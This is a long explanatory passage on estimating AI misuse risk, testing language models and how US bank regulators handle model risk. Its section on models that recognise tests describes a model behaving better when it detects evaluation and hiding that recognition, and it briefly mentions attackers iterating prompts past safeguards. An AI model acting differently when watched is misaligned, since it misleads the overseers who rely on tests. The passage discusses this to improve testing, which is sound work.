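An example with invented figures shows what an estimate of misuse risk would need. Suppose 20 groups a year seriously attempt a biological attack that would kill at least 100 people. Each has a 0.1% chance of success without an AI model and a 0.5% chance with the model's help.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 20 | 20 |
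| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Expected attacks a year | 0.02 | 0.1 |

The expected number of attacks rises from one every 50 years to one every 10 years. To estimate the full risk, an analyst would also need the likely number of deaths per attack.

A capability test provides only partial evidence about one of these factors, the chance of success. A laboratory study might show that the model helps novices follow a difficult procedure, but not whether they could buy the materials or avoid the police. It also would not measure the number of attempts. If another 20 groups tried because of the model, the expected number of attacks would double to 0.2 a year, but the test result would be the same.

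Safeguards also change the estimate. Suppose there are still 20 attempts, but account checks and filters stop 18 of the groups from getting any help. Those 18 groups account for 0.018 expected attacks and the other two for 0.01, for a total of 0.028. The same test result could therefore correspond to 0.028 or 0.2 expected attacks a year, depending on who tries to misuse the model and what stops them.

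The uncertainty grows quickly when several factors are unknown. If the true number of attempts could be four times higher or lower than 20, and the true chance of success five times higher or lower than 0.5%, the expected number of attacks could be anywhere from 0.005 a year (one every 200 years) to 2 a year.

### Capability thresholds

Because such estimates are so uncertain, most developers base decisions on what a model can do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common approach in frontier safety frameworks. Supporters argue that the probabilities of harm are unknown but developers can measure capabilities, and that safeguards have to be in place before anyone is hurt.

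The probabilities are hard to know. There have been few serious incidents to learn from, and Koessler and colleagues point out that the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about malicious groups. But a company that sets a capability threshold without estimating likelihood still makes a judgement about it. For example, if it releases a model that helps people write scam emails and withholds one that helps them attack power stations, it has decided that only the first danger is tolerable.

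Koessler and colleagues found that companies focused on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and gave less attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict if few attackers could get access to the model, or too lenient if far more people try to misuse the model than the company expected.

Measuring abilities is easier than measuring risk, although tests can miss abilities that a model has. Deciding what a result means is harder because, as Ziosi and colleagues found, companies seldom tie their thresholds to likelihood and severity. One of the frameworks assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines "High" capabilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". The definition includes no probability, so two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the same test scores showed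 a significant increase. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends thresholds specific enough that evaluators with the same resources would agree.

The best argument for capability thresholds is that they allow early action. A developer can test a model before release, while there is still time to strengthen its safeguards, whereas injury counts come too late. Regulators can act even earlier if they use the amount of computing power spent on training. The EU's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. But computing power is a poor guide to risk, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using it only to select models for closer examination.

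An early trigger still needs a margin for error. People may find ways to get more out of a model after its developer has finished testing, and a safeguard may turn out to be easy to bypass. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin to cover such possibilities, but Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often lack one. Risk can also rise without any change in capability, for example if a company connects the model to laboratory equipment or cuts its price, or if someone steals the weights.

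Companies also respond differently when a model reaches a threshold. In 2025, Meta linked its thresholds to decisions such as stopping development or withholding a release, while Anthropic and OpenAI linked theirs to sets of safeguards. Two companies that both have a "cyber" threshold therefore may not accept the same risk. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures for every manufacturer.

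### Marginal risk and shifting baselines

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that OpenAI referred to marginal risk explicitly in its 2025 framework, and that Microsoft used the same idea when deciding which safeguards to apply.

The main reason to use marginal risk is that many dangers existed before AI. In the worked example, groups would carry out 0.02 attacks a year without the model. That is 2,000 times ONR's upper level for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more people, so no AI developer could bring the total below that level by withholding a model. It makes more sense to hold the developer responsible for the 0.08 attacks a year that the model adds. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, but not for dangers that AI creates. An AI system that escapes human control has no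 earlier equivalent, so all of that risk is new.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the company's previous model was associated with 0.08 attacks a year, and a rival already sells a model as dangerous as the new one (these details are also invented).

| Baseline | Expected attacks a year at the baseline | Attacks the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI models | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| The company's previous model | 0.08 | 0.02 |
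| The rival's current model | 0.1 | 0 |

A company could truthfully report any of these three figures. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use all of these kinds of baseline, and that some also compare against human performance.

Using the rival's model as the baseline makes some sense, because if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding the new model will protect few people and deprive honest users of its benefits. But if every company uses this argument, none of them is responsible for the risk they create together. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company might also count models it expects its competitors to release, and behave recklessly partly because it expects them to. A second dangerous model can add risk even if it is no more capable than the first, because a criminal banned by one company can turn to the other, and because the rival may later improve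 its safeguards or withdraw its model.

Marginal risk is also easier to study than total risk. Researchers can give a model to one group of volunteers, give only a search engine to another, and compare how well the groups perform a task. This shows how much the model improves performance, but a fivefold improvement could mean a few more deaths or thousands. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

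Small increases also accumulate when the baseline moves. Suppose a company may release any model that adds no more than 5% to the risk from the last one. Ten releases that each add 5% would all meet this rule, but together they would raise the risk by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). In the example, the expected number of attacks would rise from 0.1 to 0.163 a year. This could happen within a year if five companies each released two models and compared each one with the latest model on the market.

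The railway rule avoids this problem because it allows no increase. AI developers could avoid it by measuring every model against the same fixed date and limiting the total increase since then. But a fixed baseline would become outdated as better vaccines or computer security reduced the danger from older tools. Reporting both the increase since the fixed date and the current total risk would show whether added risk from AI had cancelled out those improvements.

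### Bringing likelihood and severity back

Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise between capability thresholds and direct limits on risk. A developer or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then model how a capability could lead to harm and work out the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level would become the capability threshold, and staff would base their decisions mainly on it.

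In the worked example, suppose the limit is 0.05 additional attacks a year. The total could then rise from 0.02 to 0.07 attacks a year. With 20 attempts a year, the model must not raise the chance of success above 0.35%. With 40 attempts, the total could rise from 0.04 to 0.09, and the chance of success would have to stay below about 0.23%. The developer would still need to find the test score that corresponds to 0.35% or 0.23%, which is probably the hardest step. But the calculation makes the developer's assumptions visible, so a government agency with better information about the number of attempts could correct them.

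Anyone setting a limit also has to decide what period and which harms it covers. A 12-month period would suit a company's yearly planning but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A limit for one kind of harm should be lower than a limit for several kinds together. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and the blast. Regulators replaced these three limits with a single limit of 100 in a million, which is roughly their sum.

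A numerical limit on risk would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, such as acquiring a biological agent or releasing it, so that no assessor can easily steer the overall estimate. Regulators could also check the estimates or make their own. Koessler and colleagues still do not think the estimates are reliable enough for a strict rule, and want them to inform decisions alongside other evidence. Their proposal draws on a review of practice in other industries and has not been tested at an AI company.

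Campos and colleagues (2025) proposed a complete risk management framework for frontier AI, adapting practices from nuclear power and aviation. A developer states how much risk it will tolerate, then turns that into measurable thresholds for the model and its safeguards. A "key risk indicator" is a sign of danger, such as the model's score on a hacking test, and a "key control indicator" is a target for a safeguard, such as the share of harmful requests a filter must block. Once the model's hacking score reaches its threshold, the filter has to meet its target.

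Linking the two addresses a weakness of using capability alone, because the worked example showed that safeguards can change the risk severalfold. The developer still has to explain why a particular score and filter target together keep the risk within its tolerance, which requires a model of how harm happens.

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) offer a way to build one by adapting probabilistic risk assessment, a method from aerospace and nuclear engineering. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the analysts start from a capability and ask what events could follow, much as a nuclear engineer asks what might happen after a pipe bursts. They also work backwards from a harm to what would have to happen first. They then consider how a risk could grow as small effects accumulate, as people deliberately exploit a weakness or as a technology spreads through society. For example, an AI tool that makes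 a fraud slightly more convincing may cause little damage until thousands of criminals adopt it.

Murray and colleagues (2025) developed a more directly numerical method. It has five main steps:

1. Choose a few representative scenarios, such as criminal groups using ransomware against small businesses.
2. Break each scenario into a sequence of events with numbers attached, such as how often a group attacks and how likely each stage is to succeed.
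3. Estimate those numbers without AI.
4. Use benchmark results and other indicators to estimate how AI changes them.
5. Combine the estimates statistically into an overall level of risk.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 groups each attack 50 businesses a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $40,000. The total loss is $4 million a year. If AI allows each group to attack 75 businesses and raises the success rate to 3%, the loss rises to $9 million. Each change is a 50% increase, and together they multiply the loss by 2.25. A test that measured only the success rate would miss the effect of the additional attacks.

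Researchers have applied this method to nine models of cybersecurity risk. Cybercrime is a sensible starting point because attacks are common enough for analysts to check some of their assumptions against real events. A similar model of biological attacks would rely much more on expert opinion. In both cases, the fourth step is a weak point because a benchmark may contain well-defined problems with known solutions, while a real attacker must deal with unfamiliar systems and people who may notice the attack.

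Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) looked for the bottlenecks in typical cyberattacks, which are the stages that take the most skill, time or money, and estimated how much AI reduces those requirements. This helps a developer decide what to test. If finding a target's email address is already easy, a model that does it faster will make little difference, but a model that replaces a scarce expert could allow many more groups to attack.

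A useful result from any of these methods would be a range with its assumptions stated, not a single figure. Analysts often produce a range by having a computer draw a plausible value for each uncertain factor, calculate the result and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of results shows how much uncertainty in the factors affects the answer, but it can't account for an attack left out of the model. The EU's code accepts several formats, including probability distributions, numerical ranges and categories such as "unlikely" and "high impact". Ziosi and colleagues note that developers have little guidance on presenting such estimates so that readers can use them without overlooking the uncertainty.

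### What numbers leave out

Some critics think numbers make weak evidence look stronger than it is. A board of directors that reads "0.1 attacks a year" may forget that the analysts could also have defended 0.005 or 2. Ranking dangers by such figures can then misdirect money. A category such as "high" avoids false precision but can hide just as much disagreement, because one person may take it to mean 1% and another 30%. Publishing the range of estimates and the reasons for it is better than publishing only a single number or label.

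A harder problem is that attackers respond to what defenders do. A criminal who finds one model well protected will try another, whereas improving a valve doesn't make the pump next to it more likely to fail. Analysts can include some of this behaviour in their scenarios, but they can't treat last year's number of attempts as a stable rate, as aircraft engineers do with the failure rate of a part. This is a good reason to follow ONR in using qualitative threat assessments for rare, deliberate attacks, with numbers as supporting evidence.

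A different objection applies to harms to people's rights. Suppose an employer uses an AI model to sort job applications, and the model rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from other groups. The employer can measure the difference in rejection rates, but it is much harder to rate the severity of discrimination on a scale that also includes deaths and financial losses. A limit such as "no more than 1 unfair rejection in 1,000" would also imply that some discrimination is acceptable in exchange for faster hiring.

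Ziosi and colleagues report that some researchers have proposed thresholds for harms such as discrimination and deception, while others, including Yeung (2025), see serious conceptual and practical problems in treating rights this way. Capability thresholds also fit these harms poorly, because a model can discriminate without any unusual ability. The employer would do better to combine measurements with duties that do not depend on a threshold for tolerable harm, such as giving each rejected applicant a reason and a chance to have a person review the decision.

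Numerical limits can protect individuals to some extent. Koessler and colleagues note that risk thresholds tend to reflect concern for total harm and benefit, but that regulators can build in other principles. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits for places such as schools and hospitals. ONR limits the risk to each individual as well as the risk of large accidents, so an operator cannot justify a high risk to one neighbour by pointing to the number of people who use the electricity. An AI developer could likewise report the risk to the worst-affected group alongside the average risk.

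It is also unclear how to combine different harms into one decision. Some industries let an operator increase one risk if it reduces another by at least as much. A railway, for example, might do this with two kinds of collision. Few people would accept that a model's better protection of private data made up for its help with biological weapons, so a frontier developer needs separate limits for at least some harms.

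Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set limits on acceptable risk, because the public bears much of that risk. Other researchers have proposed panels that include members of the public. Until someone else sets the limits, each company in effect sets its own whenever it releases a model.

Companies can make some decisions without agreeing on a precise estimate. Robust decision making, a technique from climate and disaster planning, tests each option against many plausible futures. Suppose an attack in the worked example would cause $10 billion of harm. Suppose also that checking the identity of users who ask advanced biology questions would cost $2 million a year and halve the risk that the model adds. Even if the model added only 0.001 attacks a year, an eightieth of the original estimate, the checks would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year,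 which is more than they would cost.

Withholding the model entirely is a closer decision. If users would lose $1 billion a year in benefits, withholding it would be worthwhile only if the model added more than 0.1 attacks a year. The original estimate was 0.08, and the plausible range extends far above and below that. The company would need better evidence about the number of attempts and their chance of success, and the decision would depend on whether the company or the public had to bear the risk in the meantime.

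## Testing and validation

A risk limit is useful only if a company can show that its product stays within the limit, and for software much of that evidence comes from tests. Engineers testing ordinary products usually know what a correct result looks like and can reproduce the conditions the product will meet. Both are harder with a language model, because many different answers may be acceptable and users can ask it almost anything.

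### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a product meets its specification, the written description of what it should do. Validation means checking, with evidence, that the product is fit for its intended use. For example, an engineer can verify a bank's online mortgage calculator by comparing its results with the standard repayment formula. The calculator could pass that check but fail validation if the bank watches customers use it and finds that many mistake the monthly interest for the whole payment.

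Nobody can write a full specification for a general-purpose model. Developers publish policies on how their models should behave, but a rule such as "be helpful without causing harm" leaves the tester to decide whether a particular answer complies. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that safety requirements can never be complete in advance. Nobody can foresee every situation, and people often can't say how they would weigh competing values until they face a concrete choice.

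Engineers can still verify narrow properties. A bank might specify that its customer assistant must never send a payment above $500 without approval and must never show one customer's balance to another. A conventional program can enforce the payment limit, and engineers can verify that program like any other. A similar program can enforce the privacy rule by letting the assistant retrieve only the records of the customer who has logged in. The bank can't enforce a requirement to explain charges accurately in this way, so knowledgeable staff have to judge a sample of the assistant's answers.

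Validation depends on a stated use. A bank can validate an assistant for explaining card fees, but the result would not cover mortgage advice. A developer that sells the underlying model to thousands of companies can test only more limited claims, such as whether the model has reached a capability threshold for cyberattacks.

### What a clean test result shows

Safety tests often look for rare failures, and a test that finds none still leaves room for some. Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of failing on every request, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The probability of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

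(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million similar requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
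| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A test of 3,000 trials with no failures cannot rule out a failure rate just under 0.1%, or about 1,000 failures in a million requests. That rate might be acceptable for clumsy sentences but not for wrong drug doses. A company would need about 3 billion clean trials to show by testing alone that a failure happens no more than once in a billion requests. Aircraft engineers avoid this by calculating such rates from the reliability of parts, but a language model has no parts with known failure rates.

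If the model fails once in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16%. A team might correct that failure and rerun the same 3,000 prompts without any failures. It would still need new prompts to claim a bound of 0.1%, because it changed the model to suit the old ones.

It is also easy to write test prompts that are not independent. A tester might produce 3,000 prompts by rewording 100 questions 30 times each. If the model treats every version of a question alike, the test amounts to 100 trials and the bound is about 3%. In practice, the bound will usually lie between 0.1% and 3%.

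The bound also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If the grader misses half of them, 3,000 trials with no recorded failures are compatible with a failure rate of 0.2%. Graders are often language models. Yu and colleagues used one to grade replies to teenagers with mental health problems in a demonstration test, and its labels exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled items.

### Trials that do not resemble real use

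The failure rate from a test applies only to requests drawn from the same mix as the test questions. Suppose the bank tests its assistant on 3,000 questions in English and finds no failures, which suggests a failure rate of at most 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million requests. If 5% of its customers' questions are in Spanish and the assistant fails on 4% of those, it would fail 2,000 times per million requests in Spanish alone. To get a bound of 0.1% for Spanish speakers, the bank needs 3,000 trials in Spanish without a failure.

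Many tests differ from real use in more basic ways. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks with a scoring method) they reviewed used isolated, single exchanges. Real conversations can run to dozens of messages, and a model might refuse a request but comply later. Ziosi and colleagues add that real tasks often have vague goals and outcomes that are hard to measure, and that most assessments examine one model rather than several interacting.

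Tests of dangerous capabilities can understate what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. A model that fails a hacking task on its only attempt might solve it if given ten. Tests can also overstate problems, since one made up of trick questions will exaggerate how often ordinary users see a failure.

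A company can improve the match by sampling real requests, as Yu and colleagues recommend, though privacy rules may limit what it can keep. A new product has no real requests to sample yet, so the bank could offer the assistant first to its own staff and then to a few hundred customers, updating the test questions at each stage.

### People who search for failures

The rule of three treats requests as random draws, but an attacker can keep trying until something works. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A simple program could make that many attempts in an afternoon unless the company notices and blocks it. Even this calculation understates the risk, because attackers learn from near misses and share what works.

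Ziosi and colleagues cite several studies, some from 2025, in which small changes to prompts or to the way researchers ran a test had large effects on the results. This sensitivity adds noise to testing and gives attackers an opportunity, because they choose the wording of their prompts.

Only 33 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed involved searching for new examples of a known kind of failure, for instance by using a program to alter prompts until one got past the model's safeguards. Most used a list of prompts fixed in advance. A developer can therefore publish a low failure rate on such a list even if a determined user could get past the safeguards within an hour.

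For deliberate misuse, the effort an attacker needs is a more useful measure than the average failure rate. If a team of 20 skilled testers with full knowledge of the safeguards spends 400 hours without finding a way around them, that is stronger evidence than 3,000 safe answers to a fixed list of prompts. But the result applies only to those testers and the methods they tried, and someone may publish a better method the next week.

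### Updates and retesting

Test results apply only to the model version tested. Fine-tuning can invalidate earlier evidence, as Ullrich and colleagues warned about automated vehicles, and a supplier can replace a hosted model without its customers changing anything. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend recording details beyond a name such as "GPT-4", including the date of access, the settings, the full instructions given to the model, the version of any model used as a grader and, where possible, a checksum of the weights, which is a short code that changes if the weights do.

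When a customer repeats a fixed set of questions after an update, a larger set can detect rarer failures. With 300 questions, the customer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the failure rate after the update is 1%, but only a 26% chance if it is 0.1%. A company that runs 300 new questions a week will have 3,000 trials after ten weeks, but it can combine them only if the model did not change during that time.

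A fixed set of test questions also becomes less useful over time, because the questions may end up in the training data of a later model, which can then score well because it has seen them. A sensible retest includes both the old questions, which make two versions easy to compare, and new ones, which give a fairer estimate of how the new version will perform.

Repeating every test after every change would be too expensive for most companies. A bank could repeat all its important tests when the supplier replaces the model. When the bank rewords its own instructions, it could repeat only the relevant tests and a sample of the others. The sample is necessary because a change meant to shorten answers could also make the assistant leave out a legal warning.

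### Models that recognise tests

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, which has not always been true of other products. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, as US regulators revealed in 2015. Engineers did that on purpose, but a language model could learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it.

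Test prompts can be easy to recognize because the companies in them have invented names, the files contain only what the task requires, and a temptation to misbehave appears early. Ziosi and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 as a sign that more capable systems might undermine the accuracy of assessments of them, particularly when acting as agents. They say there is no scientific consensus on how to design tests that stay valid for such systems.

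Suppose a model recognises 90% of test prompts as tests and always behaves well when it does. If it completes 3,000 trials without a failure, only 300 of them are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%, not 0.1%. Testers usually don't know what share of prompts the model recognises, so they can't make this correction. If it recognises every prompt, another 100,000 of the same kind will provide no evidence of its ordinary behaviour.

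Testers can make scenarios harder to recognise as tests by basing them on real work, for example by copying a company's files and replacing its payment system with a harmless imitation. They can also run two versions of a scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. If the model behaves better in the obvious version, this is evidence that it responds to being tested. If it behaves equally well in both, it may be reliable or it may have recognised both as tests. Reading the model's written reasoning might settle some cases, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

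Monitoring after release provides evidence that tests cannot, because it shows how the model responds to real requests. Ziosi and colleagues describe current monitoring as largely voluntary and fragmented. Monitoring also comes too late to prevent a failure that kills many people. For that kind of failure, a developer should not base its case for release on good behaviour in tests alone. It can also restrict the model's tools and access to reduce the damage if the model behaves differently after release.

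This concern is probably minor for an assistant that explains card fees, since most of its likely failures are ordinary mistakes. It is much more serious for tests of dangerous capabilities or sabotage, where a developer might release a model because it seemed weak or obedient.

### Safety benchmarks and engineering principles

In a study that first appeared in January 2026, Yu and colleagues judged 210 AI safety benchmarks by engineering principles. They classified each benchmark by hand according to the kinds of risk it covers, how it expresses the size of a risk, and how its scores relate to real-world harm. For these criteria, they drew on a matrix of known and unknown risks, probabilistic risk assessment, and measurement theory.

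| Feature of the benchmark | Number of benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses fixed, predefined data | 186 | 89% |
| Covers only known risks with predefined triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or entirely on pass–fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Uses isolated, single exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Bases its definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
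| States which risks it covers | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

Only two of the 210 looked for risks that nobody had anticipated. Nearly all (94%) acknowledged some uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer. Few gave a range around their scores, so a reader often can't tell whether a two-point improvement is real.

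Fixed data allows fair comparisons between models, and a pass–fail score suits a question such as whether the model revealed a password. These features become a problem when a developer treats a high score as proof that a product is safe. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative because the counts depend on judgement. Their study shows how researchers design benchmarks, but not how often developers have released dangerous models because of them.

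The study makes ten recommendations for benchmark designers. Three are about coverage. Designers should state their benchmarks' blind spots, use more open-ended searches for failures, and include well-known machine learning problems that affect safety, such as worse performance on unfamiliar data. Three are about the size of the risk. Designers should adjust failure rates for how often people make each kind of request, justify their severity scales, and report uncertainty. The last four are about measurement. Designers should define each harm and say whose values the definition reflects, record exact versions, tie tests to real use, and revise those tests with the people affected.

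To adjust for real requests, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse by the share of real requests that are of that kind. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. In a collection of real conversations, these made up 0.05% and 0.14% of requests. The model would therefore fail to refuse a self-harm request about once in 91,000 requests and a hateful one about once in 15,000. (The study's figures for violent and sexual content fit the formula only if the two shares of real requests are swapped.)

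The formula is a better guide to exposure than the refusal rate alone, but it doesn't measure harm. Someone who writes about self-harm may need a kind and careful reply more than a refusal, and the formula counts that reply as a failure.

A second example extends the calculation to money. It assumes that a service handles 3.6 million requests a year and that 1% of them are attempts to trick the model into copying protected work. Of those attempts, 0.6% succeed, which makes 216 failures a year. If 0.2% of failures lead to a claim, and the average award is about $31,600, the expected cost is roughly $14,000 a year. The 1% figure covers attempts to trick a model for any purpose, so it is probably too high for copyright alone. But anyone who disagrees with it can replace that one number, which is not possible with a bare safety score.

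The demonstration test with teenagers shows how much the number of users matters. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave replies below the "good" standard 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because the study assumed that far more teenagers used it. The estimate relies on rough usage figures and is not a count of actual injuries, but it suggests that two developers with the same score may have reason to do different amounts of further testing.

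### Three parts of validation in a bank

Banks have worked under detailed guidance on testing statistical models since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7 (SR 11-7). On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, which excludes generative AI. This exclusion makes SR 26-2 a useful test of whether existing standards transfer to generative AI, because one can apply its requirements to a language model and see where they stop working.

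The Federal Reserve divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Suppose a bank licenses a language model to summarise loan applications from small businesses, and credit officers read the summaries before deciding. The table compares what each part would involve for this model and for a statistical model that predicts defaults.

| Part of validation | Model that predicts defaults | Licensed model that summarises applications |
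|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Review the choice of inputs, the assumptions and the historical data | Review the bank's instructions and the supplier's evidence, and compare with other models |
| Outcomes analysis | Compare predictions with actual defaults | Check summaries against applications, and study their effect on officers' decisions |
| Ongoing monitoring | Watch for changes in borrowers or the economy | Watch for those changes and for updates by the supplier |

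To assess conceptual soundness, a bank examines a model's design, assumptions, data and development tests. For a model that predicts loan defaults, a reviewer can ask why it uses income but not age, and whether its data include a recession. A language model's supplier, by contrast, made few choices specific to loans and may keep its training data secret. The Federal Reserve accepts that examining a model's theory is not always practical, and mentions comparison with other models as an alternative. The bank could have a second language model summarise the same loan applications, but agreement would be weak evidence because both models might leave out the same unusual debt.

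Outcomes analysis is harder for the summaries than for the default model. Staff can check a summary against the application and count the invented or missing facts, but this measures accuracy, not the effect on lending. To study that, the bank could have officers judge some applications with the summary and some without, then see which loans borrowers repaid. If 2% of borrowers default, 500 loans would produce only about ten defaults, and the bank would have to wait years for them. With so few defaults, it could detect only a very large difference.

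Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when the bank's products, clients, data or markets change. This transfers well to generative AI, where the supplier's updates are another change to monitor. The bank would want advance notice of each update, the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one, and regular checks on a sample of live summaries. A small sample can miss serious errors. If staff check 200 summaries a month and find no serious error, the serious error rate could still be 1.5%, or 150 in 10,000 applications.

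The Federal Reserve's guidance also applies to models that a bank buys, even if the supplier withholds code, data or methods. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, and should document and justify any changes it makes to suit its business. For a language model, those changes would include the bank's own instructions and any fine-tuning. If the supplier refuses to describe the training data, the bank cannot meet the expectation on development data, however carefully it tests the model.

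Banks also match the validation effort to a model's materiality, which depends on its purpose and how much business its outputs affect. They rely on "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. Both ideas apply almost unchanged to generative AI. A bank should examine a model that influences loans more closely than one that drafts meeting notes, and the reviewer should not be a manager whose bonus depends on launching the model.

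### Why regulators left generative AI out

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", but did not say which requirements would fail for these systems. Their definition of "model" suggests another reason, because it covers quantitative estimates and a summary of a loan application is not one. The Federal Reserve keeps other kinds of AI in scope, so the guidance still covers a machine-learning system that scores transactions for fraud.

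The guidance sets its scope by technology rather than by use. Oddly, it therefore excludes language models even when a bank uses one to forecast defaults, a task for which outcomes analysis would work.

Banks still have to choose their own controls for the excluded systems. The Federal Reserve says supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2, but they may act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or unsafe or unsound practices.

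There is a good case for the exclusion. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, accepts that SR 11-7 was written for statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful projects. It reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation. A bank that must produce a conceptual soundness review it cannot really carry out may write a long document that adds little safety.

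The article criticizes the agencies for removing a framework that did not fit, SR 11-7, without replacing it. Regulators wrote SR 11-7 after the 2008 financial crisis, when banks had relied on models that made confident but wrong predictions and that too few people had challenged. The article argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its language models, but the bank won't know what counts as a good answer. It also notes that the US Government Accountability Office found SR 11-7 to be legally a rule, even though the agencies had called it guidance, so banks have reason to doubt that a document's label determines how examiners will use it.

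Agents make the gap more serious. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance limits. As American Banker explains, several agents may work in one process, each using another's output, so an error can spread before anyone sees it. Suppose one agent extracts a firm's debts from its accounts, a second calculates whether the firm can afford a loan and a third writes to the customer. Validating each agent separately would not show what the second does when the first leaves out a debt.

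The critics are right that banks need some replacement, but it need not be another version of SR 11-7. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* stresses that banks have to face the risks whether or not the guidance mentions them. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools for checking that AI systems operate safely. Much of SR 26-2 could be one of those tools, because materiality, effective challenge and ongoing monitoring do not depend on a model producing numbers.

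OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the April bulletin announcing the guidance, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request would gather evidence and opinions, not set rules. It was still only planned as of July 9, according to the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

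### Supervisors who examine these models anyway

Supervisors started asking about generative AI well before any replacement appeared. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June that regulators had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations. By October, they were stepping up efforts to contain its risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

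State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have moved towards covering AI explicitly. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general have also urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal exclusion (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). CRA notes that approaches are also diverging between countries. A bank that operates in several countries may therefore have to validate a language model for one supervisor under rules that another does not apply.

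The most detailed federal document is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners issued on November 4. It applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, which SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC bases the strength of controls on what could happen if a system fails, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it, and less on its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

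The framework adapts some ideas from model risk management. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may adjust the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to how quickly a system changes, how much its answers vary and how far it depends on a supplier's updates. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. This addresses a weakness in ordinary sampling, because a bank could check hundreds of good summaries and never see the kind of error that would harm it most.

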